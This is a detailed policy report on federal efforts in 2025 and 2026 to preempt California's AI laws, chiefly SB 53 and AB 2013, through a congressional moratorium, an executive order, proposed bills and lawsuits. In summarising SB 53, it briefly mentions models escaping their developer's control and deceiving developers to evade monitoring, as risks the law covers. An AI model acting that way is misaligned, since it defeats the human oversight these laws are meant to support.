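# Newsom's California and the federal effort to override state AI laws

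## What preemption means and which California laws were at stake

In 2025 the federal government tried to stop American states from regulating artificial intelligence. Republicans in Congress first put a provision in that year's budget bill that would have kept states from enforcing AI laws for ten years (the moratorium). The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December President Donald Trump signed an executive order, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" (the December 2025 order). According to Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, the order relies chiefly on lawsuits against states, conditions on federal money and new standards from federal agencies. Trump argued that companies should not have to comply with many different state laws, and that making them do so threatens the American lead over other nations. Technology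 investors such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had urged him to act.

California had the most to lose from preemption. It has passed more AI laws since 2016 than any other state, according to a Stanford count cited in The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), and it added roughly a dozen in 2025. Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI are all based there, so a state rule that binds them is likely to shape what they sell elsewhere. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed the disputed laws and presented them as a template for the country.

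### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. The resulting displacement of state law is called preemption, and *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes its forms. The simplest is express preemption, in which Congress writes the displacement into a statute. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a history of how Congress handled earlier technologies, gives an example from 1978, when Congress barred states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* points out that the moratorium would also have been express preemption, because its text named the kind of law that states could no longer enforce.

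Courts can also infer preemption where a statute is silent. They find field preemption when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for the states, as in nuclear safety. They find conflict preemption when a company cannot obey both laws at once, or when the state law is an obstacle to Congress's goals. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that the administration will rely mostly on the obstacle argument. State AI laws have very little to obstruct, however, because Congress has passed no general AI statute, and the December 2025 order acknowledges that no national framework exists. Courts have also sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety, though Adkins and colleagues note that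 the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently.

How much state law a federal law displaces depends on whether it sets a floor or a ceiling. A floor is a national minimum that states may exceed. Federal consumer protection law is roughly a floor. It bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and states enforce their own, often stricter, laws alongside it. A ceiling forbids states to go further. When Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, Congress responded with a much weaker national standard and barred states from adding to it. Car emissions law falls in between. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules on vehicle pollution but let California, which had regulated first, apply for a waiver, and manufacturers adapted to two standards.

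The moratorium fitted neither pattern, since it would have removed state rules and put nothing in their place. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress does not typically do this. They add that it may not be allowed to, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private actors in that field. The moratorium never became law, so no court had to apply this rule to it, but the rule could threaten any later attempt to ban state laws without replacing them.

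It also matters which part of the federal government acts. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and an agency can do so by regulation, but only within powers that Congress gave it. For example, the Federal Communications Commission may override state laws that block telecommunications services, but Ropes & Gray found no explanation in the December 2025 order of how that power might extend to AI models. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone, because an order is neither a statute nor a regulation that a statute authorizes. For preemption to take effect, someone has to raise it in court, whether a company defending itself against a state, a company suing in advance, another state or the Justice Department. Companies have to obey the state law until a judge strikes it down.

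If no federal statute preempts a state law, challengers can still invoke the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it. Courts usually strike down laws that favor local firms, but they uphold a neutral law unless its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

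California won the leading recent case on this doctrine, which concerned the state's Proposition 12. The measure bans the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever they were raised, and California imports most of its pork. Producers argued that a state may not in practice control business beyond its borders. All nine Supreme Court justices rejected that as a general rule in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), and five voted to uphold the measure. State AI laws look well placed under this ruling because most treat local and outside developers alike, and California's fall heavily on Californian companies.

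The pork case helps the state less than the result suggests. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost because one of the five, Amy Coney Barrett, concluded that judges cannot weigh economic costs against moral benefits. Justice Brett Kavanaugh complained that California's market is so large that producers had little choice but to comply, and an AI company could make the same complaint. The Court also left open how to treat state laws that impose conflicting requirements, which is the harm that critics of state AI regulation predict.

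Washington can also discourage state laws by attaching conditions to federal money. The state law remains valid and enforceable, but the state forgoes a grant if it keeps the law. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* describes how the Senate's version of the moratorium tied compliance to a pool of infrastructure funding. The December 2025 order targeted the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund of about $42 billion for internet access. The Markup reported that California had a potential $1.8 billion at stake and had just committed much of it to projects that should connect more than 300,000 people. In *Federal Executive Order on State Artificial Intelligence Lawmaking*, Jungwirth and Ceja Cardenas (2025) explained to California's counties that, under the order, states may also have to sign a binding agreement not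 to enforce their AI laws while a grant runs.

### From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53

In September 2024, Newsom disappointed advocates of strict AI law by vetoing Senate Bill 1047. The bill would have required developers of large AI models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state board to oversee such models. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that it would also have imposed a form of liability on developers, and that OpenAI opposed it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computing power and ignored how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. He did not object to the state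 acting alone. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, especially if Congress did nothing, provided that it was based on evidence.

To supply the evidence, Newsom asked three academics to lead an expert report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published in June 2025, a few weeks before the Senate vote on the moratorium. It endorsed no bill and offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". It recommended that companies publish more about their models and that the state protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators who check the companies' claims. It also recommended that governments collect reports of harm after models are released and, as the technology changes,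 revise the thresholds that decide which companies a law covers.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drafted a new bill along these lines, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047 and nearly three months after the moratorium failed. Like SB 1047, it selects models by computing power, the feature Newsom had criticized most. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller models may one day pose catastrophic risks and may then need a law of their own. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 in how much it requires of companies above the threshold.

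### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

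The Act covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

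A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it secures the model against theft, and how it handles risks from its own internal use of the model. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The statute leaves the framework's content largely to the company. It sets no safety standard of its own and doesn't require a state official to approve a model before release.

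Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, including basics such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators in these reports. In addition, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must describe what they removed and why.

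Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that injures someone. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring also counts, even if no harm has occurred, as long as this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but the public gets an anonymized annual summary starting in 2027.

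The whistleblower provisions protect only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents, which leaves out most of a company's staff. A developer may not prevent them from telling the authorities or a responsible manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

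Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and reach at most $1 million per violation. That is a modest sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. The more serious risk may come from the requirement that a company follow its own published framework, because breaking those commitments is now illegal.

### The other laws at risk

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The law's text, the California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024), covers systems released since January 1, 2022 that Californians can use, whether free or paid. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) lists exemptions for security, aircraft operation and national defense. Conventus Law points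 out that the law does not define "high-level," provide a compliance mechanism or address trade secrets. In April 2026 the law firm Cooley still saw no clear pattern in how companies were complying.

SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, governs companion chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes the law's definition as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. Customer-service bots are excluded. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise, and they have further duties to users they know to be minors, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025). They may not run the chatbot without a protocol against content that encourages suicide or self-harm, which includes referring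 users in distress to a crisis line. Most of these duties began on January 1, 2026, and annual reports to the state begin on July 1, 2027, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting Requirements* (2025) stresses that operators also face possible damages claims. SB 243 is better protected from preemption than the other California laws at stake, because the December 2025 order calls for a federal law that would exempt state rules on child safety. That exemption might not cover SB 243's protections for adults.

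AB 853 expands and delays an earlier law on identifying AI-generated media. Starting August 2, 2026, according to Cooley, providers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users must offer a tool for detecting their output. They must also put a hidden mark in that output and give users the option of adding a visible one. Separate requirements begin for large online platforms on January 1, 2027, and for makers of cameras and other recording devices a year later.

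AB 316, also from the 2025 session, bars AI makers from arguing in court that the technology itself is to blame for harm it caused. AB 325, from the same session, restricts pricing algorithms; The Markup summarizes it as a ban on algorithms raising prices. The Markup named both laws, along with AB 853 and AB 2013, as ones that federal agencies might challenge.

### SB 53 and a national standard

California wrote SB 53 to work alongside federal rules. One provision lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent or stricter and be intended to address catastrophic risk, but it need not require developers to report to California. A developer that opts into the federal standard and meets it also complies with the state's reporting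 rules. A developer that opts in but falls short violates California law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding under state law. If the federal standard later weakens, the office must withdraw the designation.

This offer covers only incident reports and leaves the published frameworks, transparency reports and whistleblower rules in force whatever the federal government does. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, went further and asked the legislature to align the whole law with any future national standards, so that companies would not face duplicate requirements, provided those standards "maintain or exceed" the protections in SB 53. That condition ruled out a weaker federal ceiling, or a ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them.

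The Act also states that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, which the Constitution would ensure anyway. The next clause overrides any rule that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. California therefore accepted the argument for one uniform rule within its own borders, with the state setting that rule.

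## The attempts to preempt state laws through Congress

### The House version

Four months before Newsom signed SB 53, the US House of Representatives voted to make laws like it unenforceable. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee put this moratorium into the year's budget bill, which the committee approved in May 2025 by 29 votes to 24, along party lines, according to the National Law Review. The full House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22. The bill was a huge package of tax and immigration measures, so it is hard to tell from the vote how many members wanted to stop state AI laws.

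The moratorium would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. General laws that treat AI like any other product would have stayed in force. Shortly before the vote, the House also exempted laws that carry criminal penalties, as IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reported. Under that exemption, a state could still have prosecuted someone for spreading a sexually explicit deepfake, but the person depicted could not have used a state deepfake law to sue, according to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, a memo from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell. States could also have kept passing AI laws, though Cantwell's staff doubted that many would.

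The moratorium threatened 20 existing California AI laws and 30 proposals before the legislature, by The Markup's count. Cantwell's staff listed AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, first among the laws they expected to become unenforceable. AB 2013 applies specifically to generative AI rather than being a general law, and it carries no criminal penalty, so California could not have enforced it under the House text until mid-2035, even if the state had given up federal money.

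### Cruz's rewrite and the broadband money

Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Such bills are subject to the Byrd Rule, which excludes provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. A plain ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends money. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the moratorium, thought such a ban was unlikely to survive.

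Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition on federal money. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) describes his June 5 text, which added $500 million for AI infrastructure to BEAD, the broadband program, and required states to pause their AI rules to be eligible. Later that month he renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", but it still lasted ten years. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that it complied with the Byrd Rule.

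Cruz and Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, then disagreed about how much money a state would lose by refusing the pause. Cruz said that a state would lose only its share of the new $500 million. In a statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, his committee called the pause voluntary and said that a state that declined the new money would not have to meet any of the conditions. Cantwell said that the text applied to all of BEAD's $42.45 billion.

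Senator Maria Cantwell's argument, in a second memo from her office titled *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, depends on how BEAD money is distributed. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the federal agency that runs the program, first commits a sum to each state. The state then commits that money to the companies that build the networks. By June 2025 NTIA had completed the first step, but no state had begun the second. One clause in Cruz's text blocked the second step until a state certified that it would pause its AI laws. The clause applied to funds under "this section", which Cantwell's staff read as the entire BEAD statute. Another clause let NTIA take back money it had committed and reissue it with the AI condition.

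The memo uses the example of Utah, which requires certain businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI. Utah had a BEAD allocation of $317 million, none of it yet committed to builders. On Cantwell's reading, Utah could not have spent that money while it enforced its AI law, even if it never sought any of the new $500 million. If NTIA took the money back and Utah refused the new terms, only states that had paused their own AI laws could receive it.

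Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposes preemption, told Axios (2025) that he read the text the same way. Cantwell's case looks stronger than Cruz's because she cited particular clauses, while he mostly restated what he meant the program to do. Still, NTIA could have chosen not to take money back, and nobody ever had to settle what the spending freeze covered, though the risk alone might well have led a state treasurer to give way.

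On Cruz's reading, enforcing AB 2013 would have cost California about $21 million if the state had received the same share of the new fund as it had of the BEAD program, roughly 4 percent. On Cantwell's reading, it could have cost the state its entire $1.8 billion in BEAD money. California could have forgone $21 million, but the risk of losing $1.8 billion would have forced it to weigh a rule about training data against internet access for hundreds of thousands of people.

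### How the vote became 99 to 1

By late June, 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the provision, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, also opposed it, fearing it would override state laws on child safety and privacy. The country music industry had championed Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI tools to copy an artist's voice without consent.

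Over the last weekend of June, Cruz offered Blackburn a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five and exempted some state laws, including those on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image and likeness. The pause was still tied to broadband money, and Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* reported continued disagreement over how much of that money was at risk. AB 2013 does not protect children or performers' likenesses, so California would still have had to choose between taking the money and enforcing the law. If it had taken the money, it could have begun enforcing the law in mid-2030.

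Critics pointed out that a state could lose the power to enforce even the exempted laws if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Almost any rule that requires a chatbot company to protect children imposes some burden on its system, so the exemption would have depended on how much burden counted as undue or disproportionate.

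Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of Monday, June 30, citing "problems with the language", and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. Susan Collins, a Republican from Maine, and Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, did the same. Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support. He blamed outside interests for its failure and said those who "hated the moratorium" included China, a teachers' union leader and Newsom. Brown and O'Brien note that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed it.

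The Senate voted to strike the moratorium after four in the morning on July 1, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Cruz had withdrawn his compromise, so the bill still contained the ten-year version, and he also voted to strike it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep it.

The votes of 99 senators to remove the provision are better evidence that this particular text had become indefensible than that all of them rejected preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, so with Democrats united against the provision, four Republican votes were enough to remove it. Once Blackburn changed sides, the remaining supporters had little to gain by voting for a measure that was about to lose and that most Republican governors disliked. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had fought the moratorium, said that only hours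 earlier it had looked as though it might survive. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired the House committee where the moratorium began, promised to keep working for preemption, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

### The arguments about preemption

Supporters of preemption complain most often about the cost of complying with many different laws. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz at a Senate hearing in May 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company could comply with "50 different sets of regulation". The National Association of Manufacturers made the same complaint in a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a collection of endorsements published by Cruz's staff. But the number of laws is a poor guide to the cost, which depends on whether the laws conflict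 or require the same work in slightly different forms. Stanford researchers counted 131 AI laws across 43 states since 2016, about three per state, and many of the examples in Cantwell's memo are narrow, such as rules on election deepfakes or on a state agency's own software.

The burden on small companies is a much better argument against AB 2013 than against SB 53. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so a start-up or an open-source developer has to comply along with Google. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, later gave this as a reason to preempt the law. SB 53's heaviest duties don't apply to small companies.

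Some supporters also argued that state laws would hold American companies back in the competition with China. They would need evidence that the laws slow companies down, and posting a summary of training data seems unlikely to slow them much. Having to wait for a state's approval before releasing a model could slow them more, but SB 53 does not require that.

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution therefore gives Congress the job of regulating it. Cruz made the point in partisan terms, accusing his opponents of wanting "blue state regulations to mandate woke AI". State laws do pose a real problem, since a company is unlikely to build separate models for California and Texas, and Texans have no vote in Sacramento. But Cruz's description leaves out much of what the moratorium would have stopped. Cantwell's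 memo lists laws from Utah, Montana and Tennessee alongside California's, which helps to explain why Republican governors objected.

Opponents of the moratorium most often argued that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws with. Josh Becker, a California state senator who wrote one of the threatened laws, said states needed to keep their flexibility "in the absence of a strong federal standard". Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes. "But you know who has passed it? It is our states," she said. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who says a chatbot pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself, wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

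Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the Republican governors and defended the right of states to regulate AI. Congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, another Republican, wrote after the vote that "federalism is preserved". Their objection differs from Becker's. A good enough federal law would satisfy people who worry about a gap in protection, but it might not satisfy those who think states should decide for themselves. Both groups opposed the moratorium, which contained no federal rules. The 2026 bills added federal rules in an attempt to win over those worried about a gap.

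### From a ban to a federal standard

Before that, Republicans tried the blunter approach once more. In late 2025, at Trump's urging, they sought to add a block on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, but they dropped it in December. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial" and said that both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump signed the December 2025 order the same month, directing his advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

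The White House published the resulting framework in March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* summarizes it as a request for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would displace state AI laws imposing "undue burdens". States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers, control over where companies build AI infrastructure, and decisions about their own use of AI. They would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Under that division, SB 243, the companion-chatbot law, would have a good chance of surviving, at least where it protects children. AB 2013 and SB 53 would not, because they concern development. Blackburn, who had praised the states when she defeated the moratorium, produced her own draft around the same time. According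 to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, the bill's full name includes the words "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. In exchange, federal rules would require large developers to publish safety plans, submit to outside audits and pay up to $1 million a day for violations. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would preempt AB 2013 and part of California's law on marking AI-generated media. SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois would be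 "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it would turn a floor into a federal ceiling. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it", and found some of its federal rules consequential. It still thought Congress should reject the bill as written, but said a similar one with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

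Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. Its definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk closely resemble those in SB 53, but its requirements go further. Large developers would need an independent audit every year. The very largest would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

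The Act would preempt less than the June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office explains that states could not impose new obligations on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53 as a target. SB 53's whistleblower rules might survive, because the summary does not list whistleblowing among the preempted subjects. AB 2013 would probably survive because it deals with training data, not catastrophic risk. The Act also expressly preserves state laws that protect minors.

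These changes won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft, but not Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose main complaint was that state laws would be preempted immediately while the market of licensed safety assessors would take years to develop. The three-year limit had also been removed, so California would lose a smaller area of law, but permanently. That matters because the legislature expects to revise its rules, and the next problem may not fit definitions written in 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, shows that the bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced and lists no later action.

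Senators were negotiating a separate bill by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. This bill too would override state AI laws.

On November 19, Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) outlined the SAFE AI Act, the first bipartisan plan to reject that trade. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Under such a law, California could keep SB 53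 and make it stricter. The sponsors published a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that Congress has not passed by then expire, so the FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced, and Cruz and Guthrie will lose the committee chairs from which they pursued preemption. A ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them now has very little chance of passing. A federal ceiling on frontier safety rules is still possible, because several Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act and any bill needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Trump has asked for preemption, so Democrats who want strong federal rules may have to decide how much state power to give up in exchange.

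## The December 2025 executive order and what came of it

Trump used the December 2025 order to try to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. The official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), has six operative sections, most with deadlines in the first 90 days.

| Section | Instruction | Deadline | Legal power | Position in early December 2026 |
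|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Attorney General creates a task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | The Justice Department's power to go to court | Created January 9; joined a case against Colorado |
| 4 | The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Its role in communications policy | No sign of a list |
| 5(a) | Commerce denies some BEAD money to states with listed laws | March 11, 2026 | The BEAD statute | Still waiting on guidance |
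| 5(b) | All agencies review whether they can attach AI conditions to grants | None | The statute behind each grant | No known condition on California |
| 6 | The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | None named | Apparently not begun |
| 7 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues a statement on "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 | The federal ban on deceptive business practices | Proposal only |
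| 8 | White House advisers draft a preemption law for Congress | None | None needed | Framework published in March 2026 |

### The task force and the lawsuits

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, as Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom noted in a June 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation. The department's AI Litigation Task Force can challenge any state AI law that the Attorney General considers unlawful, whether or not Commerce has listed it.

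The task force's first case was a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had filed against Colorado on April 9. The suit challenged a law against "algorithmic discrimination", the only state law that the order singles out for criticism. The department joined the suit on April 24. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later. Colorado then enacted a replacement law on May 14, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026).

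Jung counts the case as a win for the task force, and Colorado did give way within five weeks. But the state had already postponed the law once, in 2025, and many of its politicians wanted to rewrite it. Because Colorado agreed to the pause, the case also shows little about how a judge would rule if a state fought the case.

The department argued that the Colorado law violated equal protection, the constitutional rule that states must treat people equally, because it made companies responsible for unintended differences between groups while permitting discrimination meant to increase diversity. It did not argue that federal law preempted the Colorado law. Procedure may partly explain this choice, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join a private suit about equal protection but not one about free speech or interstate commerce. SB 53 and AB 2013 do not regulate discrimination,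 so the department would need a different argument in California, and probably a different legal basis for joining or bringing a suit.

The department does not appear to have sued California over an AI law. Jung expects it to have more trouble with cases it brings on its own than it had in Colorado, where xAI was already the plaintiff.

xAI has its own case against California. It sued in December 2025 over AB 2013, arguing that the required summary of its training data would give away trade secrets and that the state was compelling it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. That ruling left AB 2013 in force without finally deciding whether it is constitutional.

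### The missing Commerce list

Section 4 required Commerce to identify state laws that conflict with the order's policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation. The list had to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. SB 53 and AB 2013 were obvious candidates under the disclosure test, and LawAI expected Colorado's law to appear too.

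There is no sign that Commerce has published its list of state AI laws, which was due on March 11, 2026. Some websites report that it was published that day, including AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*, which names SB 53 among the laws listed, and Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026). Both seem to have mistaken the deadline for the publication date. In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* reported that Commerce had neither completed nor announced the list. A White House official told Axios to expect more progress in the following weeks and months, which also suggests that the list was not yet public. Jung still found no list on June 22.

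Commerce's list would not have struck down any law. *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a preview by the law firm Baker Botts, explained that the Justice Department would still have to sue and win an injunction, which could take months or years. But two other parts of the order depend on the list. Under section 5(a), a state becomes ineligible for broadband money if Commerce has listed one of its laws. Under section 6, the FCC's 90 days begin when the list appears. Commerce's delay therefore held up both the financial penalty and the proposed federal disclosure standard.

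### How much broadband money California could lose

The order's mandatory penalty covers much less than the $1.8 billion that The Markup said was at stake for California. Section 5(a) makes states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds", the money left after a state pays to build its networks. About $21 billion was left nationally, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026), and states and other interested groups had discussed spending it on digital literacy, devices and cheaper service.

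California's allocation is approximately $1.86 billion, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which runs the program in the state. The construction plan that NTIA approved awards $1.42 billion of that to connect 270,571 locations, according to Fierce Network, a telecommunications news site. That leaves about $440 million, a little under a quarter of the allocation. Section 5(a) probably put less than that at risk, since NTIA announced in September 2026 that it would spend some of the leftover money on another round of construction.

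NTIA has repeatedly put off deciding what states may do with the rest. In March it delayed its guidance for a second time, according to StateScoop. In June its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that the guidance would come "this summer", but the September notice left other uses to a later document. The day after that notice, the agency said the later document was not coming right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). States were still waiting at the end of the month (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). California has therefore not had to choose between this money and its AI laws, but like every other state, it has been unable to spend the money.

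The construction money has caused a separate dispute. In November, Neenan (2026), in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, reported that advocacy groups had urged California to refuse $1.4 billion because they feared accepting it would preempt state regulations. That sum is the part of the allocation exempt from section 5(a)'s AI penalty.

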